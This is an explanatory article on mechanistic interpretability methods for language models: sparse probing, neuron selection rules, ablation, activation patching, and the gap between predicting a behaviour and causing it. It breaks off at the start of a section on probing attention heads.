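# Sparse probing and hierarchical search for candidate components in large language models

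## Components, candidates and the tests applied to them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and nobody designs the mechanisms that result. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms. Researchers often start by asking which parts of the network are responsible for a particular behavior, such as refusing a harmful request or recalling a capital city.

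Large language models have too many components to study one at a time, so researchers first draw up a shortlist. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can measure or alter separately, and a shortlisted component is called a candidate until it passes an independent test. Sparse probing and hierarchical search are two ways to draw up the shortlist. A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a handful of the model's internal values, and the components whose values it uses go on the list. In a hierarchical search, researchers first test large pieces of the network, such as whole layers, and then look only inside the pieces that pass. The name "hierarchical module search" covers a family of such procedures rather than one standard algorithm.

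### The parts of a transformer

The models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the central object of this design as the residual stream, the running sum of the previous layers' outputs. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back.

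A layer has an attention part and a feedforward part. The attention part moves information between token positions through several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned rule for which earlier tokens to draw on. In the text "The Colosseum is in", a head might carry information about the landmark from the position of "Colosseum" to that of "in", where the model produces the next word.

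The feedforward part (many papers write MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) treats each position on its own. Leaving out some normalising and constant terms, it computes

a = σ(W₁h), and then h′ = h + W₂a

where h is the residual stream at one position, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Each entry of a is the activation of one neuron. A neuron therefore has input weights, which determine when it is active, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the stream when it is. Newer models compute the activation with an extra gate, but a neuron is still one entry of the vector that enters the second matrix. For a head, the activation is the vector the head puts out.

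According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads and 14,336 neurons in each, or 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons in total. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reports 348,160 neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B, with 10,240 in each of its 34 layers. Mistral Large, a model with about 123 billion parameters, has 8,448 heads and about 2.5 million neurons, according to the specifications in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026).

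### Are single neurons sensible units?

A feature here is any property of the input that most people would recognise, such as the text being in French or a word being a verb. A monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature, and a polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated ones. One would expect polysemantic neurons if a model has more features to represent than it has neurons, because some neurons must then represent more than one feature. Packing many features into fewer dimensions in this way is called superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found a clear case in the compound "social security". Three neurons in one early layer each responded to the compound, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases, so no single neuron was a reliable sign of it. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" from other token combinations almost perfectly, so the sensible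 unit for that feature is a small group of neurons.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that attention heads can be polysemantic too, and that there is evidence that some representations span several layers. However, Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons in the middle layers that each seem to represent one thing, such as French text or code in the language Go, though they warn that nobody can yet prove a neuron monosemantic. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports that Arora and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps of a question leading from a city to its state to the state's capital. A neuron-level search is therefore reasonable for some features but unlikely to work well for others,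 and researchers generally do not know beforehand which kind they are looking for.

### Why a cheap screen comes first

The thorough approach would be to test every possible set of components and keep the best. A collection of n components has 2ⁿ subsets. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B that is a number with 309 digits. Restricting the search to small sets barely helps: Gemma 3 4B has about 60 billion pairs of neurons and about 7 × 10⁴⁸ sets of ten. Nor is there a clever way round in general, since finding the k most predictive neurons out of d is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case without the work exploding as the problem grows. (A k-sparse probe, which uses at most k neurons, needs shortcuts for exactly this reason.)

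Exhaustive testing works on very small groups. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons; with 30 neurons there would have been more than a billion. He first had to screen the neurons, ranking them by a quick estimate of their individual effects, measuring the more promising ones properly and keeping 12. He concedes that such a screen favours neurons that matter on their own and can miss neurons that matter only in combination.

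What about giving up on sets and altering each neuron singly? An alteration typically needs its own run of the model, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. With 500 prompts, altering each of Gemma's neurons in turn would take about 174 million runs. Merely recording the activations takes 500 runs, because every run yields the activation of every neuron at once. This gap in cost is why researchers screen by recording and save the alterations for the shortlist. (Another way to shrink the bill is to alter whole groups at a time.)

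### Watching and interfering

The low-compute screen also measures something different from the compute-intensive test. To get the screen's observational score, researchers run the model on prompts with known labels, such as "refused" and "complied", and check whether a component's activation predicts the label. To get the test's interventional score, they change the component's output during a run, let the rest of the computation proceed and check whether the answer changes.

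Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the notation of causal inference to distinguish observational from interventional findings. An observational finding has the form p(y | h) ≠ p(y), where h is the activation and y the behaviour, meaning that knowing h changes the probability of y. An interventional finding compares p(y) with p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" means forcing the activation to the value h̃. For example, if a layer's activations predict refusal, this shows that refusal is decodable from that layer but not that the layer computes it, because something earlier in the network could cause both the activations and the refusal.

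A component can predict a behavior perfectly without contributing to it. Suppose a model replies in French exactly when the prompt is in French. Two neurons in one layer, A and B, have identical input weights, and both have activation 1 on every French prompt and 0 on every other prompt. Neuron A's output weights add something to the residual stream that makes French words more likely, while neuron B's output weights are all zero. A probe on B alone predicts the language of the reply with 100% accuracy on any number of new prompts, but forcing B to zero changes nothing because B adds nothing to the stream. No observational score can distinguish A from B, however much data is collected, because their activations are always the same.

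A neuron can be a good detector of a feature and still have little effect on the model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues tested neurons that were active almost only on French text by fixing them at zero. In a model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, fixing one such neuron at zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8%. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, the rise was 0.2%.

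A component can also affect a model's output even if a probe would be unlikely to find it. Yavuz gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capital cities with two answer options, and picked 12 neurons whose removal hurt performance most. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin (its score for the right option minus its score for the wrong one) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Yet the chosen neurons' activations were nearly constant from question to question, so a screen based only on activations could easily miss them.

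A good enough decoder could read an object's identity from the retina, but that would not show that the retina recognises objects. Neuroscientists have long known about this problem, which they call "decoding from the retina", as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) explain in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*. They also cite an experiment in which probes recovered a property that researchers had inserted into half of the inputs at random. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probing should serve only to generate hypotheses. That seems right, and generating hypotheses is enough for drawing up a shortlist of candidates.

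### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that has nothing to do with the current prompt. The value may be zero (zero ablation) or the component's average over a dataset (mean ablation). Activation patching instead uses the output that the same component had on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome":

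1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one component, such as the feedforward part of one layer, with the saved output.
3. See how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved.
4. Repeat for the next component.

If swapping in the component's output makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", the component carries some information about which landmark the prompt is about. The method's strength is that the similarities between the two prompts act as a control. Both are in English and about a location, so a component that encodes only those facts has much the same output on both, and swapping it changes little. Ablation lacks this control, so it could spoil the answer by damaging the grammar. The choice of the other prompt affects which components the experiment picks out. For example, patching from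 the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would pick out components that track the language.

Patching can be done in two directions. Noising, used in the Louvre example, puts activations from the altered prompt into the normal run to see which ones break the behaviour. Denoising puts activations from the normal run into the run on the altered prompt to see which ones restore it.

Zero ablation can mislead, because a component may never output zero in ordinary use, and the damage may come from putting the network in an unfamiliar state. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, lists it as the option for when no contrasting pair of prompts is available. When Yavuz replaced the activations of his 12 capital-city neurons with values from other capital questions, instead of zeros, the 27% effect vanished. Zeroing had removed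 a nearly constant signal that the model depends on, and there was no evidence that it had removed anything about Paris.

### Four claims about a set of components

Once a set of components has survived some of these tests, there are four different things one might claim about it.

1. The set predicts the behaviour. A classifier that sees only these activations gets the label right on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in choosing the components or fitting the classifier. This is a detection claim.
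2. The set is necessary. Ablating or noising it breaks the behaviour.
3. The set is sufficient. Restoring these components alone, in a run on the altered prompt, brings the behaviour back.
4. The set is the unique place. These components carry the behaviour, and no other set would have done equally well. This is a localization claim.

Prediction takes the least evidence to establish and uniqueness the most, because a claim of uniqueness covers all the sets that nobody tested. Cavus and colleagues illustrate this difference in their re-examination of a published claim that a tiny number of neurons is associated with hallucination, the production of false or unsupported answers. On trivia questions, a probe using nine of Gemma's neurons reached an AUROC of 0.811. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Suppressing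 the nine lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a real but modest effect. However, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with some other neuron. The re-examination supported the claim that a few neurons can be used to detect hallucination, but not the claim that hallucination is localized in them.

Heimersheim and Nanda show that a component can pass a test for sufficiency and fail one for necessity, or the reverse. Suppose component C becomes active if either A or B is active. Noising A alone does nothing, because B is still intact, so A looks unnecessary. Denoising A alone restores the behaviour, so A is sufficient. If C instead needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, and denoising only one doesn't restore it. The first arrangement occurs in real models, where researchers have found backup heads that take over when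 another head is ablated. In one study, this compensation made up for about 70% of what was lost. An ablation score can therefore badly understate what a component does in normal operation.

A component late in the network can restore the behaviour by itself even when earlier components normally contribute to it, because its saved activation already contains the results of their work. Definitions of sufficiency also vary, so two papers that report a "sufficient" set may have run quite different experiments. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), on how models make verbs agree with their subjects, counts a component as sufficient if intervening on it has roughly the effect of swapping a singular subject for a plural one in the prompt. A different standard, faithfulness, requires the behaviour to survive when everything outside the chosen set of components is ablated.

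A set of neurons that is sufficient to change a model's answer need not be the only such set. Yavuz asked three small models who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. He could shift the answer from Scar to Simba by patching 12 neurons with their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is, and in one of the models four of the 12 were enough. He did the same with other two-step questions. Among the questions where patching the full group changed the answer, he found two subsets with no neuron in common that each made the model prefer the wrong answer in 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. These are pilot-scale results from models with fewer than two billion parameters, but they show that finding a set that changes the answer doesn't establish that it is the set that matters.

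A set of components may be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits, connected sets of components that researchers consider responsible for a task, across six tasks and five models. For circuits made of attention heads and whole feedforward blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the circuit of a different task. These circuits shared most of their components, while circuits made of single neurons overlapped only between closely related tasks. A coarse component can therefore pass a test of necessity for one task because nearly every task needs it.

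## How a sparse probe selects neurons

In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A sparse probe is a classifier that may use only a handful of neurons, and choosing those neurons is harder than fitting the classifier to labelled activations.

### The problem in symbols

Take one layer with d neurons. Each example i has a vector aᵢ of d activations and a label yᵢ, which is +1 if the feature is present and −1 if it is absent. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds a constant b, and predicts that the feature is present if the total is positive. A k-sparse probe is the solution to

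minimise Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, w·aᵢ + b) over w and b, subject to ‖w‖₀ ≤ k

where ℓ is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse, and ‖w‖₀ is the number of weights that are not zero. Without the constraint, a laptop can solve this. With it, every subset of k neurons is a separate fitting problem. One layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and therefore about 9 × 10¹⁷ subsets of five. At a million fits per second, trying them all would take about 30,000 years.

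### Two earlier rankings

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) used a probe to rank neurons in translation models and language models built from recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. They trained a linear classifier on all the neurons at once to predict, for example, a word's part of speech, and ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. During training they added the elastic net penalty, λ₁Σ|wⱼ| + λ₂Σwⱼ². The first term, the L1 penalty, drives most weights to zero but tends to keep only one neuron out of a group that all carry the same signal. The second term counteracts that tendency, because dividing a weight W evenly between two identical neurons halves the sum of squares from W² to W²/2.

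Dalvi and colleagues checked the ranking in two ways. For English parts of speech in a translation model, the classifier reached 93.5% with all neurons. When they set everything except the top tenth of neurons to zero, the same classifier reached 69.8%, and with only the bottom tenth it reached 15.8%. That looks like a very good ranking. But when they trained a new classifier on each tenth, the top neurons reached 89.1% and the bottom ones 80.6%. The first test mostly shows which neurons the original classifier relied on. The second shows how much information the neurons hold, and the supposedly worst tenth held plenty. (Accuracy on this task is also easy to come by: guessing each word's most frequent part of speech already gets 91.6%.)

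Weights are a questionable measure of a neuron's importance. A neuron with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect as one with large activations. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) objected that weights depend on the neurons' variance, on their correlations with each other and on the penalty. They proposed instead a greedy search that first picks the neuron that best predicts the label on held-out data, then repeatedly adds the one that most improves the prediction. For BERT, an early transformer whose representation of a word has 768 entries, choosing 50 neurons this way would require training about 38,000 separate probes per property.

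They get around this by modelling the activations for each value of the label (past tense, present tense) as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions with a mean vector and a covariance matrix. Deleting the other neurons' entries from the vector and the matrix gives the Gaussian for any subset of neurons. Bayes' rule then turns the Gaussians into a probability for each label. The Gaussians therefore need fitting only once, which makes the greedy search practical. Across 36 languages, an average of 35 of the 768 neurons was enough to capture a reasonable share of the information about a grammatical property, and two neurons largely separated the English past from the present. The method assumes that activations follow a bell curve, and many don't.

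In both of these studies, a "neuron" is any entry of a word's representation. Gurnee and colleagues probed only the neurons inside the feedforward part, where the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the model computes. One could rotate the residual stream without changing the computation by adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it, so there is little reason to expect its single entries to mean anything. As a check, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons of four early layers with random mixtures of neurons. The best single neurons predicted compound words better than the best random mixtures did.

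### The selection rules

The cheapest rule scores each neuron by the gap between its average activations in the two classes:

sⱼ = | mean of aⱼ over positive examples − mean of aⱼ over negative examples |

and keeps the k neurons with the highest scores. It ignores spread, so a neuron with large and erratic activations can outrank one with small and reliable activations. The F-statistic, which Gurnee and colleagues also tried, corrects for this by comparing the variation between the classes with the variation inside them.

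Mutual information, H(y) − H(y | aⱼ), measures how much knowing the neuron's activation aⱼ reduces uncertainty about the label y, where H is the entropy in bits. This rule can also find a neuron with medium activation on French text and either very low or very high activation on everything else, but that is of little use here because a linear probe could not use such a neuron.

Both rules score each neuron separately. The L1 rule instead trains a probe on all the neurons together, with an L1 penalty, and keeps the k neurons with the largest absolute weights. A neuron that adds nothing to the rest tends to get little weight. However, the objections to weights apply here too, and small changes in the data can change which of several similar neurons gets the weight.

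Adaptive thresholding repeatedly trains a probe and keeps only the neurons with the largest weights. The first probe uses many neurons and is trained with an elastic-net penalty. Each later probe is trained only on the neurons kept from the previous round, until one remains. Gurnee and colleagues used this method to go from 256 neurons to one. Retraining is important because the weights change when neurons are removed. If two neurons shared the weight for a feature and one is removed, the retrained probe puts all of that weight on the other. The method never restores a removed neuron, so it can't correct an early mistake.

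Optimal sparse probing tries to solve the original problem directly by searching for the best subset of k neurons and proving that no other subset has a lower loss. It is exact but slow, and practical only for small k.

Gurnee and colleagues trained an ordinary logistic regression on the neurons each rule selected and tested it on held-out data. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are high when a probe finds most of the positive examples with few false alarms. They are averaged over models and features, using the best-scoring layer for each combination. This inflates the scores for every rule, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

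| Rule | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

Selecting neurons with a subtraction and a sort scores within two points of every other method and takes a small fraction of the running time. The slower methods score higher only when the probe needs a combination of several neurons.

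None of the rules chose from the whole layer. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference for each layer and feature, and gave optimal sparse probing only the top 50. They say they applied this filter before every experiment, so even the "random" neurons were probably drawn from the more promising part of the layer, which may be one reason why eight of them do so well.

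The filter can discard a neuron that is useful only in combination with another. Suppose neuron D's activation equals the length of the text, plus 1 if the text is in French, and neuron E's activation equals the length alone. If French and other texts are equally long on average, E has a mean difference of zero and the filter discards it. Yet D minus E identifies French perfectly. Even an exhaustive search over the remaining neurons cannot find this pair.

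### When the two best neurons are duplicates

Even with no filter, the k neurons that perform best individually may not form the best group of k. Suppose there are 100 French texts and 100 texts in other languages, and each neuron has an activation of either 1 (active) or 0 (inactive) on each text. Neuron A is active on 80 of the French texts and no other texts. Neuron B is an exact duplicate of A. Neuron C is active on 50 of the French texts and no other texts. Those 50 include 40 of the 80 French texts where A is active and 10 of the 20 where A is inactive, so C's activity is independent of A's within the French texts.

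| Neurons used | French texts caught | F1 | Mutual information with the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, or B | 80 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| C | 50 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 80 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| A and C | 90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The mean differences are 0.8 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C, so the mean-difference rule picks A and B. Scoring each neuron separately by mutual information gives the same pair. But adding B to A doesn't help, because B is active only when A is. The best pair is A with the weaker neuron C, or equally B with C. A greedy search finds this pair because only C helps in the second round.

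An L1 penalty does not determine how the weight is divided between A and B, because every division gives the same predictions and the same penalty. The solver may put all the weight on A, which leaves a place for C in the final pair, or split the weight between A and B. The elastic net splits it evenly, so C makes the final pair only if its weight is more than about half of what A would have had alone.

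The pair A and C is what the researcher wanted for predicting the label, but it may not be the right list of candidates, because it leaves out B, which is as good a detector as A. This omission could be serious. In an earlier example, two neurons had identical activations but only one affected the model's output. An optimal search can't distinguish between them, so it may keep the inert neuron and discard the one that matters. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsest classifier can leave out important neurons that are redundant within the probing data. They suggest iterative pruning, which means removing the neurons already found, searching again, and repeating until nothing useful is left. This gives a longer list, which is usually better for a screening step.

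### What "optimal" covers

The exact search comes from Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*. They add a penalty of ‖w‖²/(2γ) to the loss, where a small γ means a heavy penalty. For any set s of neurons, let c(s) be the lowest total that a probe can reach with those neurons alone. The search for the set with the lowest c(s) goes as follows:

1. Start from a guess, such as the set that an L1 probe picks. Fit a probe on it, which gives c(s) and, at no extra cost, an estimate of how much the total would change if each neuron joined or left the set.
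2. Use these estimates to draw a flat surface through the value at the starting set. Because c is convex (it curves upwards everywhere, if one allows fractional membership in the set), the surface never lies above c. It is therefore a lower bound on c for every possible set, including all the sets that nobody has fitted.
3. Find the set of k neurons for which the lower bound is lowest. Fit a probe there and add the new flat surface to the old one.
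4. Repeat. The lower bound rises with each round, and once it reaches the total of the best set found so far, no other set can be better.

Each flat surface cuts away sets that cannot be the best, which is why the method is called "cutting planes". The procedure always ends with the best set, but it can take a long time. In simulations with 1,000 features, 30 of which determined the label, Bertsimas and colleagues found that the search needed fewer than twenty cuts when examples were plentiful. When examples were scarce, it needed thousands of cuts and hit a three-minute limit.

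In the same simulations, an L1 classifier whose size the researchers tuned on validation data kept including irrelevant features even as the number of examples grew, while the exact method converged on the true 30. On real gene activity data from 1,145 lung cancer patients, the exact method used 50 of 14,858 genes to tell two types of tumour apart and the L1 method used 171, with almost equal accuracy (AUROC of 0.982 and 0.987). A researcher who uses L1 to make a shortlist will have more candidates to test later, but that is tolerable. The exact method's results also assume that a small true set exists, and whether one does in a language model is still an open question.

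The guarantee covers only sets of neurons that passed the filter. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose 5 neurons from 50, compared with 9 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 5 from a whole layer of Gemma. The guarantee also requires the search to finish, and Gurnee and colleagues set a limit of 60 seconds, which the search often reached, especially for larger k. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, the search tends to find the best set early and spend most of its time proving that no other set is better, so an interrupted search may well have found the best set without proving it.

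Gurnee and colleagues note that a set is optimal only for a given strength of penalty, and that they often had to set the penalty fairly high to make the search converge. The formulas in *Sparse Classification* imply that a heavy enough penalty reduces the exact method to the one that takes the least compute. The estimated gain from adding neuron j is (γ/2)(Σᵢ αᵢaᵢⱼ)², where αᵢ measures how strongly example i influences the fit. The probe is a support vector machine, and under a very heavy penalty all its examples have influence of the same size, positive for one class and negative for the other. With equally weighted classes, the sum is then proportional to the difference between the class means, so the optimal set is the k neurons with the largest mean differences. In the example above, the exact search would return A and B, the duplicates. Nothing suggests that the experiments used a penalty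 this heavy, but the effect may help explain why the exact method scored so close to ranking neurons by mean difference.

### A good ranking or a good classifier?

If a probe on ten selected neurons reaches 85% accuracy, the selection may have been good, or the classifier may have been good enough to work with mediocre neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that earlier studies ranked neurons with a probe and then judged the ranking by the same probe's accuracy, which does not separate the two explanations.

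To separate them, they paired different neuron rankings with different classifiers. They used nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes such as tense and gender, and three layers of a multilingual version of BERT, which gave 156 usable combinations. For each combination, they ranked the 768 neurons by the weights of a linear probe, by the greedy Gaussian search, and by Probeless, a method that uses no probe. Probeless scores each neuron by adding up the absolute differences between its mean activations for every pair of label values, which is the mean-difference rule when there are only two values. They used each ranking forwards and backwards, added a random one, and tested all seven rankings with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier.

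In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with random neurons, or even with a ranking's worst neurons, than the linear classifier did with the best neurons from its own ranking. Sometimes the activations were so far from a bell curve that the Gaussian classifier failed, and the linear classifier beat it using random or reversed neurons. Comparing the two methods only with each classifier paired with its own ranking would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about the rankings, depending on the attribute.

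When the same linear classifier was tested on both selections, it did better with the Gaussian search's neurons for small sets and with those from its own ranking for larger sets. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the greedy Gaussian search misses more good combinations as the set grows, and that it overlooks informative neurons whose activations are not bell-shaped.

The Gaussian classifier succeeded partly by memorising words. Selectivity measures this by subtracting a probe's accuracy on a control task, in which every word type gets a random label, from its accuracy on the real labels. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising words. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian classifier was less selective than the linear one in every combination. This is unsurprising because it has many more parameters. With 50 neurons, it has 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances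 for each label value, while a linear probe for a yes-or-no label has 51 parameters. A 5-sparse linear probe has six, and Gurnee and colleagues cite this small capacity as an advantage of sparse probing.

They also present optimal probes as a remedy for the confusion between ranking and classifier. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since a poor selection cannot explain a poor score if the search has proved that no five neurons do better. But the proof covers only the 50 neurons that the search considered, and the result still depends on both the set of neurons and the linear classifier. Another kind of classifier might do better with other neurons. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), which builds on the performance-based approach, acknowledges a related gap: it compares probes by how much information they extract, while the purpose of such probing is to find which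 parts of a representation encode a property. Pairing each ranking with each classifier, as Antverg and Belinkov did, remains the more direct check and takes little work.

Even an optimal probe would not address their second complaint, that neurons may encode information the model does not use. To measure use, they altered the top-ranked neurons and looked at the words the model then produced. For tense, they moved the activations of a present-tense word towards the average for the past, or the reverse, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. The edit succeeded if the model produced the same word in the other tense, such as "slept" for "sleeps". For English tense in layer 2, the success rate levelled off at 38% with 30 neurons from Probeless, 39% with 60 from the linear ranking and 26% with 150 from the Gaussian ranking. The Gaussian ranking came last in this test, although it had done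 best with small sets in probing. Probeless, the simple method that usually trailed the other two in probing, mostly did best. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless.

This comparison somewhat favours Probeless. Each step is proportional to the difference between the class means, and Probeless picks the neurons for which that difference is largest, so its edits are bigger. The other two rankings don't have this advantage, and the gap between them still shows that a ranking can score better in probing without selecting neurons that have more influence on the output. Setting neurons to zero had very little effect. For Spanish gender, zeroing 50 neurons caused errors on 1% of words, while shifting the values of 50 caused errors on 49%. The researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without changing the model's output.

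### Building the dataset

A probe finds whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, even if the researcher had something else in mind. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for neurons that represent being a politician (is_politician). If all the examples are names of people, some politicians and some not, a neuron for anything political (is_political) will separate them just as well, because no negative example mentions a party or an election. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron for people in general (is_person) will do nearly as well, because few random tokens are names. A good dataset would need both people who are not politicians and political text without people's names as negatives. More generally, the negatives should include every correlate the researcher can think of, though unforeseen correlates remain a risk.

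Their dataset of 21 compound words illustrates this principle. For "social security", they took 2,000 snippets that end with the compound, 4,000 that end with "social" and some other word, and 4,000 that end with another word and "security". A neuron that responds to either word alone would therefore fail to distinguish the compound. They also left out compounds in which either word makes the other too predictable. For facts about people, they used each name at most three times so that a probe could not succeed by recognising a few celebrities. They probed only at the surname because first names reveal gender.

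A search for neurons that identify particular kinds of athlete instead found neurons that, across the whole vocabulary, were active on most words related to a given sport. The exception was the ice hockey neuron, which seems to be a neuron for Canada. The data for the language probes came from the European Parliament, where the texts are all similar in style and subject, and the researchers concede that a probe might detect style or topic rather than language.

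Features like "this text is in French" raise another difficulty because they belong to a whole passage, while activations belong to single tokens. The usual solution is to average each neuron's activation over the passage, or take the maximum, and train the probe on the result, but this discards information about which tokens activated the neuron. Suppose a neuron is active only on French nouns, and a quarter of the tokens are nouns. Its average over a French passage is a quarter of its activation on nouns, and its average over an English passage is zero, so the average separates the two languages perfectly. The probe's result therefore doesn't show whether the neuron responds to French in general or only to French nouns. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this by recording the selected neurons' activations on every token, which takes little compute when only a few neurons are left.

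### Reading precision and recall

A probe can be wrong in two ways, and the balance between them is informative. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN), F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A neuron with high recall and low precision is active on nearly all the positive examples and on many others too. It may represent something broader than the label, or it may be polysemantic. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for passive verbs, they found such a neuron, which was active on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and on participles that describe nouns. Low recall with high precision suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than the label. A probe for verbs in general found a neuron that was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but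 not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and there is no reason to expect a trained network's categories to do so.

Precision depends on how common the feature is, and features are far more common in probing datasets than in real text. Suppose a neuron is active on 95% of the tokens with a feature and on 1% of the tokens without it. In a dataset where a fifth of the tokens have the feature, its precision is 96%. In ordinary text, where the feature might occur once in 1,000 tokens, its precision is about 9%. In one real case, a neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95 on the probing data, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are too rare among random negatives to lower the F1 much.

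### What the 2023 searches turned up

Gurnee and colleagues found many individual neurons in early layers that detected a compound word almost perfectly on the probing data. It took a wider range of text to show that these neurons were polysemantic. Looking up a neuron's strongest activations, the usual quick check, can be just as misleading. For one neuron that responds to "prime factors", 16 of the 20 strongest activations across 10 billion tokens of text were on a fragment of certain German words, so someone who saw only that list would miss the neuron's response to "prime factors".

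The neurons for languages and programming languages held up better. When the researchers looked at every token, these neurons were active almost entirely within one context, and ablating them did damage mainly in that context. The damage from ablating a single French neuron in each model fell from 8% in the smaller model to 0.2% in the larger one, which has about 43 times as many neurons. This 40-fold drop is roughly what one would expect if the work is spread over more neurons, though two neurons are far too few to establish a rule.

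Sparse probes did poorly at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Accuracy kept rising until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected something like how unexpected a word was, rather than whether the statement was false. They also found single neurons that predict whether a person is alive, or their gender or occupation, but ablating those neurons one at a time barely affected the model's ability to answer questions about these facts. These 2023 results come from small models and are best read as a demonstration of what the method can find and how it can go wrong.

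### Superposition or composition?

Suppose that no single neuron predicts a feature well, but three neurons together predict it almost perfectly. The feature may be in superposition, spread over several polysemantic neurons as "social security" is, but Gurnee and colleagues show that the same scores can arise in quite different ways.

The feature might be a union of narrower features. A model could have no neuron for athletes but have one each for footballers, baseball players and basketball players. Each neuron alone would have low recall for "athlete", but together they would cover most cases. The feature might also be an intersection of broader ones. A probe for living female footballers would do badly with any one neuron, but well with three that represent being alive, being female and playing football. Each of these neurons could be perfectly monosemantic, in which case the model would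 have no separate representation of living female footballers, and only the probe would combine the three.

Unions are fairly easy to distinguish from superposition, because only one of the neurons is active on each positive example, whereas in superposition they are active together. This test does not work for intersections. All three neurons are active on a living female footballer, just as all three "social security" neurons are active on that phrase. Distinguishing an intersection from superposition requires checking what else each neuron responds to. The feature is a composition if one neuron is active on women in general and another on football in general, but superposition is the better explanation if each is active on many unrelated phrases. This judgement depends on what each neuron's activations mean across large amounts of text, which cannot be determined from the curve of F1 against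 k.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models of different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models represent features with fewer neurons on average, but use more neurons for some features. For text in capital letters, they suggest that a small model might have one neuron, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, for constants in Python code and for people shouting online. A sparse probe would then need more neurons to detect capitals in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific.

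## Probing attention heads and sparse autoencoder features

If it takes several neurons to detect a feature, the neuron may be the wrong unit to search over. Alternatives include attention heads, which are larger units built into the architecture, and sparse autoencoder features, which a second network learns from the model's activations.

### Sparse across heads, dense inside them

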